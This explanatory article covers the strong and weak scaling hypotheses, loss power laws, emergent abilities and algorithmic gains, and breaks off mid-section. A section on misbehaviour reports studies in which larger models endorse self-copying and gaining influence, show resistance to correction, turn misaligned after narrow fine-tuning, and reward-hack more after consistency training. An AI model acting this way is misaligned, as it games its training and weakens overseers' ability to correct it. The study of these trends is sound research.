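# Strong and weak versions of the scaling hypothesis and what each implies for AI risk

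## What the strong and weak scaling hypotheses claim

The scaling hypothesis is the idea that artificial intelligence improves mainly because people train larger systems on more data with more computing power. The strong version holds that scaling up a known learning method is enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches humans across most intellectual work. The weak version holds that scale is a major and necessary driver, but that researchers must also find new algorithms and better ways to use data. People who study AI risk argue over the two versions because each suggests a different answer about how soon very capable systems will exist and how much warning anyone will get.

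Nearly all the systems in question are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. To train a language model, engineers feed it text, called the training data, and have it assign probabilities to what comes next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true continuation more probable. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and it falls as the model gives the true continuation a higher probability. Researchers check the loss on text they kept out of training, so that a model cannot score well by memorising. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data. Current models also go through post-training, a later stage that includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts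 tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward.

In the debate about AI risk, timelines are estimates of when general or superhuman AI will arrive. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level, and it may be gradual or sudden. A catastrophe is an outcome on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

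### Branwen's two versions

Gwern Branwen distinguished a strong scaling hypothesis from a weak one in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 just after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had much the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but 117 times as many parameters, for a total of 175 billion. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, though nobody had built in that ability. Branwen had expected the gains from increasing size to fade before that point, and took the continued gains as support for an old minority view in AI research.

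The strong hypothesis, as Branwen states it, is that once researchers have a scalable architecture, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. A scalable architecture is one that researchers can apply fairly uniformly to many kinds of problem, as the brain seems to apply its own circuitry. One example is self-attention, the mechanism that relates each piece of a text to the others in the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. Branwen compares this scaling to the way human brains look like scaled-up primate brains. On this view, somebody still had to find an algorithm worth scaling, but that part of the work is done.

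Branwen attributed the strong hypothesis to OpenAI, and in particular to Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both worked there at the time. The essay describes OpenAI as a startup betting on a truth that its richer rivals did not believe. It attributed the "weak scaling hypothesis" to Google's DeepMind. On this view, AGI requires finding the right algorithms, in effect by reproducing a mammalian brain module by module. Compute matters a great deal because each module will be very large and expensive, but people still have to invent and tune each one, with little risk or surprise until the final assembly. Each module can also scale, because no special ingredient separates humans from rodents. A laboratory that had built a general intelligence at a rat's level could therefore reach a human's just by scaling it up.

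Branwen inferred these views as an outsider, from what the two laboratories had built. DeepMind had the hardware and money to build a model like GPT-3 but had not done so, and it drew heavily on neuroscience. In the notes, Branwen attributes the weak view mainly to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, but is unsure about his co-founder Shane Legg.

Statements from 2026 support these attributions fairly well. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, what the hypothesis is now that so much training consists of reinforcement learning. Amodei answered that he still held the view he wrote down in 2017 as the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He said that clever new methods matter much less than about seven things: compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an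 objective that can scale (such as predicting text or earning rewards), and a couple of measures that keep the arithmetic stable. He also said that scores in reinforcement learning rise linearly with the logarithm of training time, as they did in the earlier stage of training.

Hassabis told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that large foundation models, today's big general-purpose networks, would certainly be a key component of AGI, and that he was unsure only whether they would be the sole component. When pressed, he leaned towards needing one or two more big innovations, in areas such as learning continually after training, memory and long-term planning. This view no longer rests on the brain's modules, but it is still the weak version. Someone can hold the weak version and still expect AGI soon. In that January interview,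 Hassabis estimated five to ten years. In April he still listed continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved. By October he had shortened his estimate to two or three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

### The same adjectives for different claims

The terms also have a second usage. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) call "weak" the claim that a model's loss falls as a power law when training compute grows, and "strong" the claim that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as the loss falls. Neither claim is about whether scale is enough for general intelligence, and believers in either of Branwen's versions can accept the weak one. A reader who learns that "the weak scaling hypothesis" has good evidence behind it, and takes the phrase in Branwen's sense, will wrongly conclude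 that the evidence shows a need for new algorithms. Below, "strong version" and "weak version" keep Branwen's sense, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's weak and strong hypotheses are called the loss claim and the ability claim.

The loss claim has a simple mathematical form. If C is training compute and L is the loss, then

L = a · C^(−k)

where a and k are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Branwen's essay uses a version for the GPT-3 family with a = 2.57 and k = 0.048, counting compute in petaflop/s-days (a quadrillion operations per second, kept up for a day). GPT-3 took 3,640 of those, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times more compute brings the loss down to about 1.24. Put another way, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a tenth of whatever loss is left, and goes on doing so for as long as the law holds.

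Rushing and Gomez-Lavin regard this claim as plainly falsifiable. Researchers can train a larger model and check whether its loss lies on the curve; if the curve flattens, the claim is false. Experiments have so far found the power law across many kinds of network and data. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find the claim uninteresting by itself, since almost nobody would care about a falling loss that had no connection with what models can do.

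An argument about what good prediction requires connects the two. Branwen presents it in stages, with figures that are only illustrative. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character of English. Learning that "e" is common and "z" is rare reduces this to about 5, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. Near 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. After that, the gains become tiny and require harder skills. For example, telling "he" from "she" correctly throughout a text saves less than 0.02 bits per character. Humans manage roughly 0.7 bits. According to the argument, the remaining gap consists of everything the model still gets wrong about causes, motives, physical objects and logic, and a model could close it only by getting those things right. Memorising would not be enough, because the internet contains more sums, for instance, than any table could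 hold. A table is a simple way to predict a little arithmetic, but at some point a procedure for addition predicts better and takes up less room.

Branwen called this reasoning logically impeccable but admitted never finding it convincing before GPT-3. Training might require more text than exists. A network might also spend its whole capacity on learning more facts and never learn to reason. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, who call the idea the compression hypothesis, regard it as partly supported. They cite an experiment in which a network trained on the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board that affected its moves. They add that researchers have done little to show how such internal models develop during training.

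They object that the ability claim's logical form makes it unfalsifiable. They use two marks of an emergent ability from earlier work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues: it appears sharply, going from almost nothing to near-full performance, and nobody could easily have predicted when. A hypothesis that includes this unpredictability doesn't predict which ability will appear, or at what model size. A new skill in a larger model counts in its favour, but the lack of one doesn't count against it, because the skill may appear in the next model.

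Measurement raises two further difficulties. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of score. Arithmetic in the GPT models seems to appear abruptly if only a fully correct answer earns credit, but it improves smoothly if the score counts how many symbols are wrong. Tests designed for people also may not measure the same thing in a machine. People who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, which is the reason for thinking that the parts reflect a common faculty. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite an analysis in which language models' scores lacked this pattern, so an "IQ of 150" for a model means very little.

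The argument is sound against the ability claim as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin define it, but believers in scale need not define it that way. "A model with a hundred times this compute will solve these problems" is a testable claim. Their criticism is fair in that people seldom make predictions this specific. Branwen made the same complaint at the end of 2020, when almost no researcher had gone on record about what the next sizes of model would be able to do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment of the science, still said that overall capability improves predictably with scale but that the arrival of particular capabilities is hard to foresee. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin do not conclude that models lack abilities. They compare abilities to temperature, which existed before anyone had a thermometer to measure it.

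### Claims that come apart

The term "scaling hypothesis" covers the loss claim, the ability claim and the claim that scale is sufficient. People often add a fourth, historical claim, that scale accounts for most of AI's progress so far. None of these claims implies the next, though people tend to assert them together as if it did. At each step, some people accept one claim and reject the next.

One can dispute the step from loss to ability without disputing the claim about loss. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) accepts that models follow power-law trends but denies that the trends measure intelligence. With unlimited time and computing power, a system could solve any task by exhaustive search without learning anything. As resources grow, models might therefore score better and better on benchmarks with less and less insight, unless the benchmarks also penalize the time taken.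 Real models may be far from that limit, but the position is still coherent.

Many more people, including Hassabis, accept that abilities grow with scale but not that scale is sufficient. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) takes a harsher view, accepting that the scaling curves are real but arguing that scaling delivers "broader narrow intelligence", systems that cover more and more tasks while their structure stays fixed and people go on making the design choices. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether the present trajectory will continue from whether it leads to the right destination. They would look for the answer in whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more get better at tasks unlike anything in their training. Further gains on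 familiar benchmarks would not settle the question, because both sides expect them.

The claim that scale is sufficient can mean that a model of some size would be enough, or that one of an affordable size would be. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) concedes that scale will work eventually, but points out that the claim depends entirely on the word "eventually". Branwen once estimated how much compute would be needed. Supposing that GPT-3 made about twice a human's prediction error, the curve would reach human level at some 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. Branwen's essay calls this extrapolation irresponsible, and matching humans at guessing text may not amount to general intelligence. But the estimate shows how much depends on growth rates. If the compute in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, as it had appeared to be doing, it would reach that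 level in 2027. If it grew fourfold per year, the past decade's average according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), it would get there around the end of 2030. A somewhat flatter curve would have put the required compute beyond any budget. The strong version has consequences for risk only if "large enough" means a size that somebody can pay for. Without that limit, it is as hard to refute as the ability claim, since a believer can always ask for a bigger model.

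The historical claim is the least precise, because it depends on what counts as scale. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 follow-up, Branwen wrote that the field's improvement was "almost entirely due to hardware and making better use of hardware". But better algorithms also make better use of hardware. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, break its yearly growth into a factor of 1.5 from better chips, 2.5 from more spending and 3 from better algorithms, or about 11 altogether. If the factors are independent, algorithms contributed nearly half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. With their higher estimate of 6 for algorithms, the share is more than half. Someone who counts all effective compute as scale and someone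 who counts only chips and spending can therefore disagree about what drove the same decade of progress.

Scaling's share of past progress does not determine whether further scaling will be enough. Genewein and colleagues call scaling the main driver of the past decade's progress, but they also report a "relatively broad consensus" that today's recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI. Conversely, a believer in the strong version can credit the Transformer with much of the progress since its invention and still hold that no further invention of that kind is necessary.

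### How much novelty each version allows

Few people defend a strong version that allows no new ideas. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), which is critical of the hypothesis, defines it as the claim that more parameters, data and compute will lead towards general intelligence "perhaps in combination with architectural refinements". The *International AI Safety Report* adds a similar qualification, and Sarma and colleagues describe people who think scaling is sufficient as expecting incremental architectural improvements along the way. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that scaling up "also involves innovation". If the strong version allows enough refinements, it becomes the weak version, and the change can go unnoticed.

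The two versions can be distinguished by asking whether more compute could have replaced a new idea. Branwen thought that recurrent networks, the older design that reads a text one step at a time, would probably have worked as well as Transformers, whose advantage seemed to be mostly efficiency. On that view, the Transformer saved time and money but made nothing newly possible. The strong version is compatible with any number of such improvements. According to the weak version, the current method lacks at least one idea without which it will level off short of general intelligence or reach it only at a cost nobody could meet. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since an idea that cuts the compute required by a factor of a billion is necessary in practice. It also leaves Amodei's position open to dispute. Reinforcement learning was an addition to text prediction, and whether text prediction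 alone would have reached the same abilities at an affordable size is an empirical question that his listing both objectives in 2017 does not settle.

A third position, the new-paradigm view, lies outside both versions. It holds that general AI will come from a different learning algorithm, not from enlarging the present one. Patel put an objection of this kind to Amodei, paraphrasing the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton. The objection was that people learn to use a spreadsheet or a web browser without billions of dollars' worth of data and purpose-built practice environments. If models need all that, it continued, they lack the core of human learning, and the industry is "scaling the wrong thing". Amodei agreed that it is a real puzzle why models need so much more data than people do, but guessed that it would not matter, because training does part of what evolution did for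 the human brain. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, argues that models which generate text piece by piece cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and the capacity to plan. Hassabis's weak version differs from LeCun's position because Hassabis rejects the idea that such models are a dead end. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects the new algorithm to need surprisingly little compute.

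Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm, which the weak version predicts, from paradigm shifts, which the new-paradigm view predicts. They call a change an evolution if a large community is already working on it with frontier-sized models, as is the case for continual learning, longer memory and robust decision-making. A paradigm shift would be something like a wholly new architecture or optimisation procedure. The distinction matters for forecasting because they think only scaling has historical data to fit a curve to, and they consider true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict.

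The strong and weak versions can be compared on when, how suddenly and how dangerously advanced AI would arrive. Under the strong version, timing depends on money, chips and data, while the weak version adds a wait for discoveries, which is of unknown length and could be short. Suddenness is harder to compare because people measure it differently. Sarma and colleagues contrast two measures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and calls minutes to days fast and decades to centuries slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, which would still be the fastest economic change in history. Suddenness depends largely on whether capability grows in step with spending or a new method can immediately use a hardware overhang, a stock of existing machines. The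 measure of danger to compare is conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that superhuman AI arrives in a particular way, because an argument that AI will come sooner does not by itself show that it will be more dangerous.

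## Experiments that increase scale and hold the method fixed

Researchers test the loss claim by training the same kind of model many times, changing only its size, data or compute, and recording the loss. Over the range they cover, the results support the loss claim strongly and the ability claim in part. The results don't distinguish the strong version from the weak one, because both predict that a good method will produce better results at larger scale.

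### Measuring the power law

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern at OpenAI. The team collected 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of, about 23 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) in all, and set aside 660 million tokens for testing. They trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, and varied the amount of text about a thousandfold. They plotted test loss against parameters, data and compute on logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line. As long as nothing else was in short supply, the points fell on straight lines, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute.

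"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports experiments that varied the shape of a network while keeping the number of parameters constant. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Both networks were Transformers, so the comparison shows only that changing a Transformer's proportions at a fixed size has little effect on its loss. It doesn't show that a different design would do as well at the same size.

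With exponents this small, each improvement requires far more compute than the last. On Branwen's GPT-3 curve, increasing compute a thousandfold from GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days lowers the loss only from about 1.73 to about 1.24 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This reduces the model's uncertainty, on average, from that of a choice among 5.7 equally likely tokens to that of a choice among 3.5. Halving the loss on this curve would require nearly two million times as much compute.

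The line cannot stay straight forever, because a writer could often have chosen a different word, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data, but they calculated where their equations would start to contradict each other. They had concluded that data should grow slowly as compute grows, so at some point the law for compute would predict a lower loss than that amount of text could support. They put that point at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7, and warned that the figures were highly uncertain. GPT-3 came close to it within months. Branwen's figure of 1.24 assumes more than 300 times the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues expected the law to have failed.

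*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, writes the scaling law with a floor, so that only the loss above the floor shrinks as a power of compute. The law describes one experimental regime, and its slope may differ in another. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the floor might be a more meaningful measure than the total loss, and that even a slight decrease in it could represent a large gain in quality. This fits Branwen's argument that the last fractions of a bit require the hardest skills.

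### What it means to hold the method fixed

Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained over 400 models and found that the earlier experiments had misjudged how to divide compute between model size and data. In one of their three analyses, they chose nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes within each, giving the smaller ones more text so that every run used the full budget. For each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, which they took as the best size for that budget. Smaller models had too few parameters to make full use of their text, and larger ones were trained on too little text.

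They also fitted all the results with a single formula, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. Reducing one penalty does not reduce the other. All three analyses indicated that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly three times as much of each. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data.

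Part of the disagreement arose because Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning rate schedule for every run, whatever its length. The learning rate is the size of the adjustments that training makes to the parameters, and engineers usually lower it towards the end of a run. A loss measured partway through such a run looks worse than it would in a run planned to end there, because the learning rate is still high. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run. To hold the method fixed, researchers therefore have to keep the same rule for choosing the settings and let the settings themselves change with scale, because frozen settings become worse tuned as scale increases.

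To check their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion and was trained on over four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, so dividing the compute better between parameters and text made training more efficient. The comparison did not fully isolate this change, because Chinchilla also used a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two runs at large scale, and they noticed a slight curve in what should have been a straight line.

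Both papers predate current training methods. Laboratories no longer build their best models just by training them to predict ordinary web text at the recommended proportions. They select and generate much of the data, and they add reinforcement learning, for which nobody has published a scaling law as widely accepted as those in the two papers.

### The conditions under which scale helps

Enlarging a model is easy to try, but for most of the history of neural networks it often failed. It works only when several things are right at once, and larger models make most of them harder to get right. The straight lines can obscure this by making scaling look like a law of nature that anyone could have found by building a big model.

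For scaling to work, the training objective must leave no shortcuts. Next-token prediction is unusually good in this respect because a model can lower its loss only by predicting the text better, whereas an image classifier can succeed using a small part of the information in each picture. The data must contain enough structure for a better learner to keep improving, so it can't be too simple or mostly noise. The network must be able to represent that structure, and the signals passing through its layers must not explode or vanish as it grows. The optimiser must also remain stable. Plain gradient descent tends to fail on large language models, and large-scale training became practical with a more elaborate optimiser called Adam.

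Finally, the engineering must be sound. A programming error might leak information about the next token into the model's input. A small model lacks the capacity to exploit the leak, so the experiment appears to work. When the model is scaled up, it learns to use the leak, and its apparent skill collapses when it has to generate text itself.

Given these conditions, a curve that flattens may reflect either a fault that a better optimiser would fix or a real limit of the approach. In the strong version, the phrase "a scalable method" assumes that the conditions, which have held for text prediction across many orders of magnitude, will continue to hold all the way to general intelligence. In the weak version, at least one of them will fail before then, perhaps because the network cannot represent something it needs or because the data do not contain it.

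A mismatch between the data and the goal is especially hard to detect because it need not affect the loss curve. The web contains far more gossip and advertising than new mathematics. At first, a model that improves at predicting the web also improves at mathematics. Later, it can keep lowering its loss for a long time by learning the habits of obscure forums while its mathematics hardly improves, and the loss may still follow the power law perfectly.

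### From lower loss to new abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues gave the ability claim its best-known evidence in 2022. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they defined an ability as emergent if models perform at the level of chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Their examples included reasoning in several steps and translating after seeing only a few samples. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues traced these jumps to the choice of score.

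Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with the same probability, and only a perfect answer counts. With a probability of 0.5 per token, the model succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 0.8 it succeeds 11% of the time, at 0.95 60%, and at 0.99 90%. Accuracy per token has risen steadily, but the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. By choosing a harsh enough score, Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced such jumps in image models that nobody had thought of as having emergent abilities.

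This objection weakens the idea that something discontinuous happens inside the model, but it is less reassuring to anyone who has to prepare for what models can do. The harsh score is often the one that matters in practice, since a computer program with one wrong token may not run. Some jumps also remain under a different scoring method.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) is the broadest check on predictability. It re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related models' performance to their loss, and classifies the shape of each curve. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, followed no trend or was too noisy to extrapolate.

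A task counts as unpredictable here even if performance on it suddenly leaps, which is just what the ability claim describes, so the 61% figure does not show that scale fails to help on those tasks. Some of the irregularity also comes from how the experiments were set up. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that used the same tasks and some of the same training text. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, while a trend did appear in the study with the wider range. The text used to measure the loss can also matter. On one test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured the loss on computer code instead.

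Better measurement recovers some of the lost predictability. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, studied MMLU, which other researchers had cited as an example of unpredictable emergence. Compute explained only 28% of the variation in loss when the model had to answer with a letter, but 61% when they scored the letter together with the full text of the answer. The best accuracy hardly changed. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from loss, and it also worked for three model families from other developers that they had left out of the fit.

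The link between loss and ability depends on what else stays the same. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained on the same data that reach equal loss have matching capabilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds that accuracy often follows simple power laws in controlled experiments but frequently departs from them in realistic conditions. In those conditions, developers use different training pipelines, and post-training can change performance a great deal without any change in pretraining compute. The evidence that ability follows scale predictably is therefore strongest in controlled experiments, which least resemble how companies now build models.

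These experiments cannot test the claim that scale is sufficient. No point on a loss curve marks the beginning of general intelligence, so a steady trend does not show how much further the loss must fall. A model can also lack an important ability while its loss stays on trend. Rare kinds of reasoning would reduce the loss even less than choosing correctly between "he" and "she" in Branwen's example, which makes it hard to notice when a model is lowering its loss in some other way. Because the method never changes, the results also cannot show whether a new idea would have produced the same ability sooner, or produced one that the old method never would.

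### Does misbehaviour shrink or grow with scale?

A model with a lower loss predicts its training text better, but it doesn't necessarily behave more as people want. Hoffmann and colleagues found a small example of this when they compared 25,000 passages written by Chinchilla with Gopher's. An automatic classifier gave Chinchilla an average toxicity score of 0.087 and Gopher 0.081, practically the same, although Chinchilla predicted text much better.

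Held and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure such tendencies with the method fixed. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text: one of openly licensed material, one of filtered web pages, and one that mixed web pages with machine-written rephrasings. The training budgets ran from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. They wanted to know whether scale closes the gap between two kinds of test, so they divided the error on one by the error on the other and fitted a power law to the ratio:

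G(F) = γ · F^Δβ

F is the compute, γ reflects the initial gap, and the gap narrows as compute grows if Δβ is negative and widens if it is positive. The gap between academic subjects narrowed. On the openly licensed text, the smallest models were 29% worse at the humanities than at science and engineering, but the gap was under 5% at the largest budget. Models improved on every variety of English, but the gap between American English and both Nigerian and Sri Lankan English widened. Models tended to improve more slowly on varieties with fewer speakers online.

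Risky behaviour was measured with 154 sets of questions that Anthropic had earlier generated with a language model. Each question offers an answer that fits a worrying tendency, and the score is the average probability the model gives those answers. As compute grew, models became more likely to endorse statements about improving themselves, gaining influence and copying themselves. The score for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of the model's own aims, barely changed, moving by between −0.06 and +0.02 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, depending on the training text. The score for incorrigibility, or resistance to correction, fell by 0.03, 0.29 and 0.39 points on the three collections of training text.

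Held and colleagues conclude that scale by itself strengthens the tendencies tied to competence and influence, but not the adversarial ones. The evidence is thin because all the scores lie within a few points of 50%, so the models barely prefer one answer to the other. The largest training budget was also about 3,000 times smaller than GPT-3's, and no model had gone through post-training. The study does show that "risk" is too broad a category for a single scaling law. The trend in one tendency doesn't reliably predict the trend in another, and it is even less reliable for predicting conditional risk.

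In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how the kinds of mistakes models make change with scale. They gave models each question at least 30 times and divided the error into bias and variance. Bias is consistent error, as when a model always picks the same wrong option, and variance is the scatter among its answers. They define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so a model can become more incoherent even as both its bias and variance fall. If bias fell from 5 to 1 and variance from 5 to 3, for example, incoherence would rise from 50% to 75%.

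One study compared models of different sizes in the open Qwen3 family, up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained Transformers of increasing size to imitate an algorithm that finds the minimum of a function step by step. Increasing size reduced bias (consistent error) much faster than variance (scattered error), which suggests that the models learned what the goal was sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

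Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their tasks had clear correct answers, and they believe the training objectives were close to the intended ones. When an objective is wrong, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, and many safety researchers worry most about this case. The length of a model's reasoning also predicted incoherence better than its size did.

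Other experiments in 2026 deliberately damaged models to test whether large ones were more fragile. A model trained further on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can begin to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested for it in GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, had both complete 240 neutral sentences, and used a third model to score the results from 0 to 10. The difference between the copies correlated with model size at 0.67, and at 0.90 when the bad habit was reckless medical advice. Of the open models, only the two largest chat models, both above 200 billion parameters, consistently showed emergent misalignment after the code training.

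This comparison does not hold the method fixed, because the models came from several developers who had trained them differently. A few very large models also account for most of the correlation, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Stopping the training early could often prevent the damage in runs on code. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein kept at least 90% of the skill this way and found no significant misalignment. This was harder with medical advice, because the misalignment appeared along with the skill. The harm that a careless procedure can do seems to grow with model size.

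A cleaner comparison within one model family supports the same conclusion. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports experiments in which Qwen3 models repeatedly learned from outputs they had produced when given the cue "Excellent" as extra information. This training increased misalignment on harmful requests more in each larger model, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest models complied with such requests more often before training, so they had less room to get worse. The paper attributes the pattern to larger models responding more strongly to their input, which gives the training a stronger signal to amplify.

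Scale can also reverse the effect of a remedy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) took models with a known fault and tested training that rewards a model for agreeing with itself. One fault was reward hacking, or earning the reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. At 7 to 20 billion parameters, the training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs. At 70 billion, it did so in none, and reward hacking rose by 23% on average. By contrast, the training reduced emergent misalignment in 61% of the smaller runs and in all ten of the larger ones. A developer who had tested the training only on small models would have had reason to expect some improvement in both faults, but using it at 70 billion parameters would have made reward hacking worse.

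## Experiments that change the algorithm at different scales

Researchers compare a new method with an old one by training networks with each and calculating how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. This ratio is the compute-equivalent gain. If an old network needs 3 × 10^18 operations to reach a loss that a new one reaches with 10^18, the gain is 3.

Many forecasts treat the gain as a fixed number, as if a threefold improvement in a small experiment were also threefold in the largest training run. That is true only of scale-independent improvements. The gain from a scale-dependent improvement changes with the amount of compute, and the scaling laws show how this can happen. Suppose that, leaving aside the floor, the old method's loss falls as a · C^(−α) and the new method's as b · C^(−β). To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs some larger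 amount C′ for which a · C′^(−α) = b · C^(−β). Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives

gain(C) = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every level of compute. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows as a power of compute. For example, with α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, the gain rises about 1.8-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, so a gain of 2× at 10^16 operations becomes about 63× at 10^22.

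A gain can also shrink as compute increases. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary from the research organisation Forethought, cites evidence that filtering the training data helps when compute is limited, but that not filtering at all is best when there is enough compute.

### Small changes that don't multiply

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) made the fullest set of such comparisons in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, based on published models, that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If each improvement multiplied efficiency by a fixed factor, then removing the improvements from a modern model and measuring their effects should give factors that multiply to about 22,000. The paper first appeared in November 2025. A revision in November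 2026 changed several numbers, and commentaries still quote the old ones.

They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one (ablation). For each variant, they retuned the learning rate and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every variant reached. In the paper's current version, the biggest gain, 1.87×, comes from moving the normalisation step, which keeps signals in a stable range, to the start of each block of the network. AdamW, a modern optimiser, gives a 1.67× gain over plain gradient descent with momentum. A newer way of encoding word order gives 1.44×, and a newer activation function gives 1.17×. The learning rate schedule changes the compute needed by less than 5%.

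The gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with four of the modern components reverted at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern network would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), the recurrent network that was standard for language before 2017. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. They compare testing components separately to putting a Model T's engine into a modern car. The engine would do worse there than it did in the Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

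The exact size of the shortfall depends on how the gains are estimated. These figures come from lines fitted to many runs, while individual training curves give 2.7× instead of 1.33× and 5.9× instead of 7.9×. Either way, the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains, and no gain at this scale comes near 22,000×.

### A gap that widens with compute

To test whether the remaining gains appear only in larger models, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at eight widths each on the same web text. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 11.2 million. They tuned the learning rate with equal effort for each design, subtracted an assumed floor of 1.9 from the loss, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

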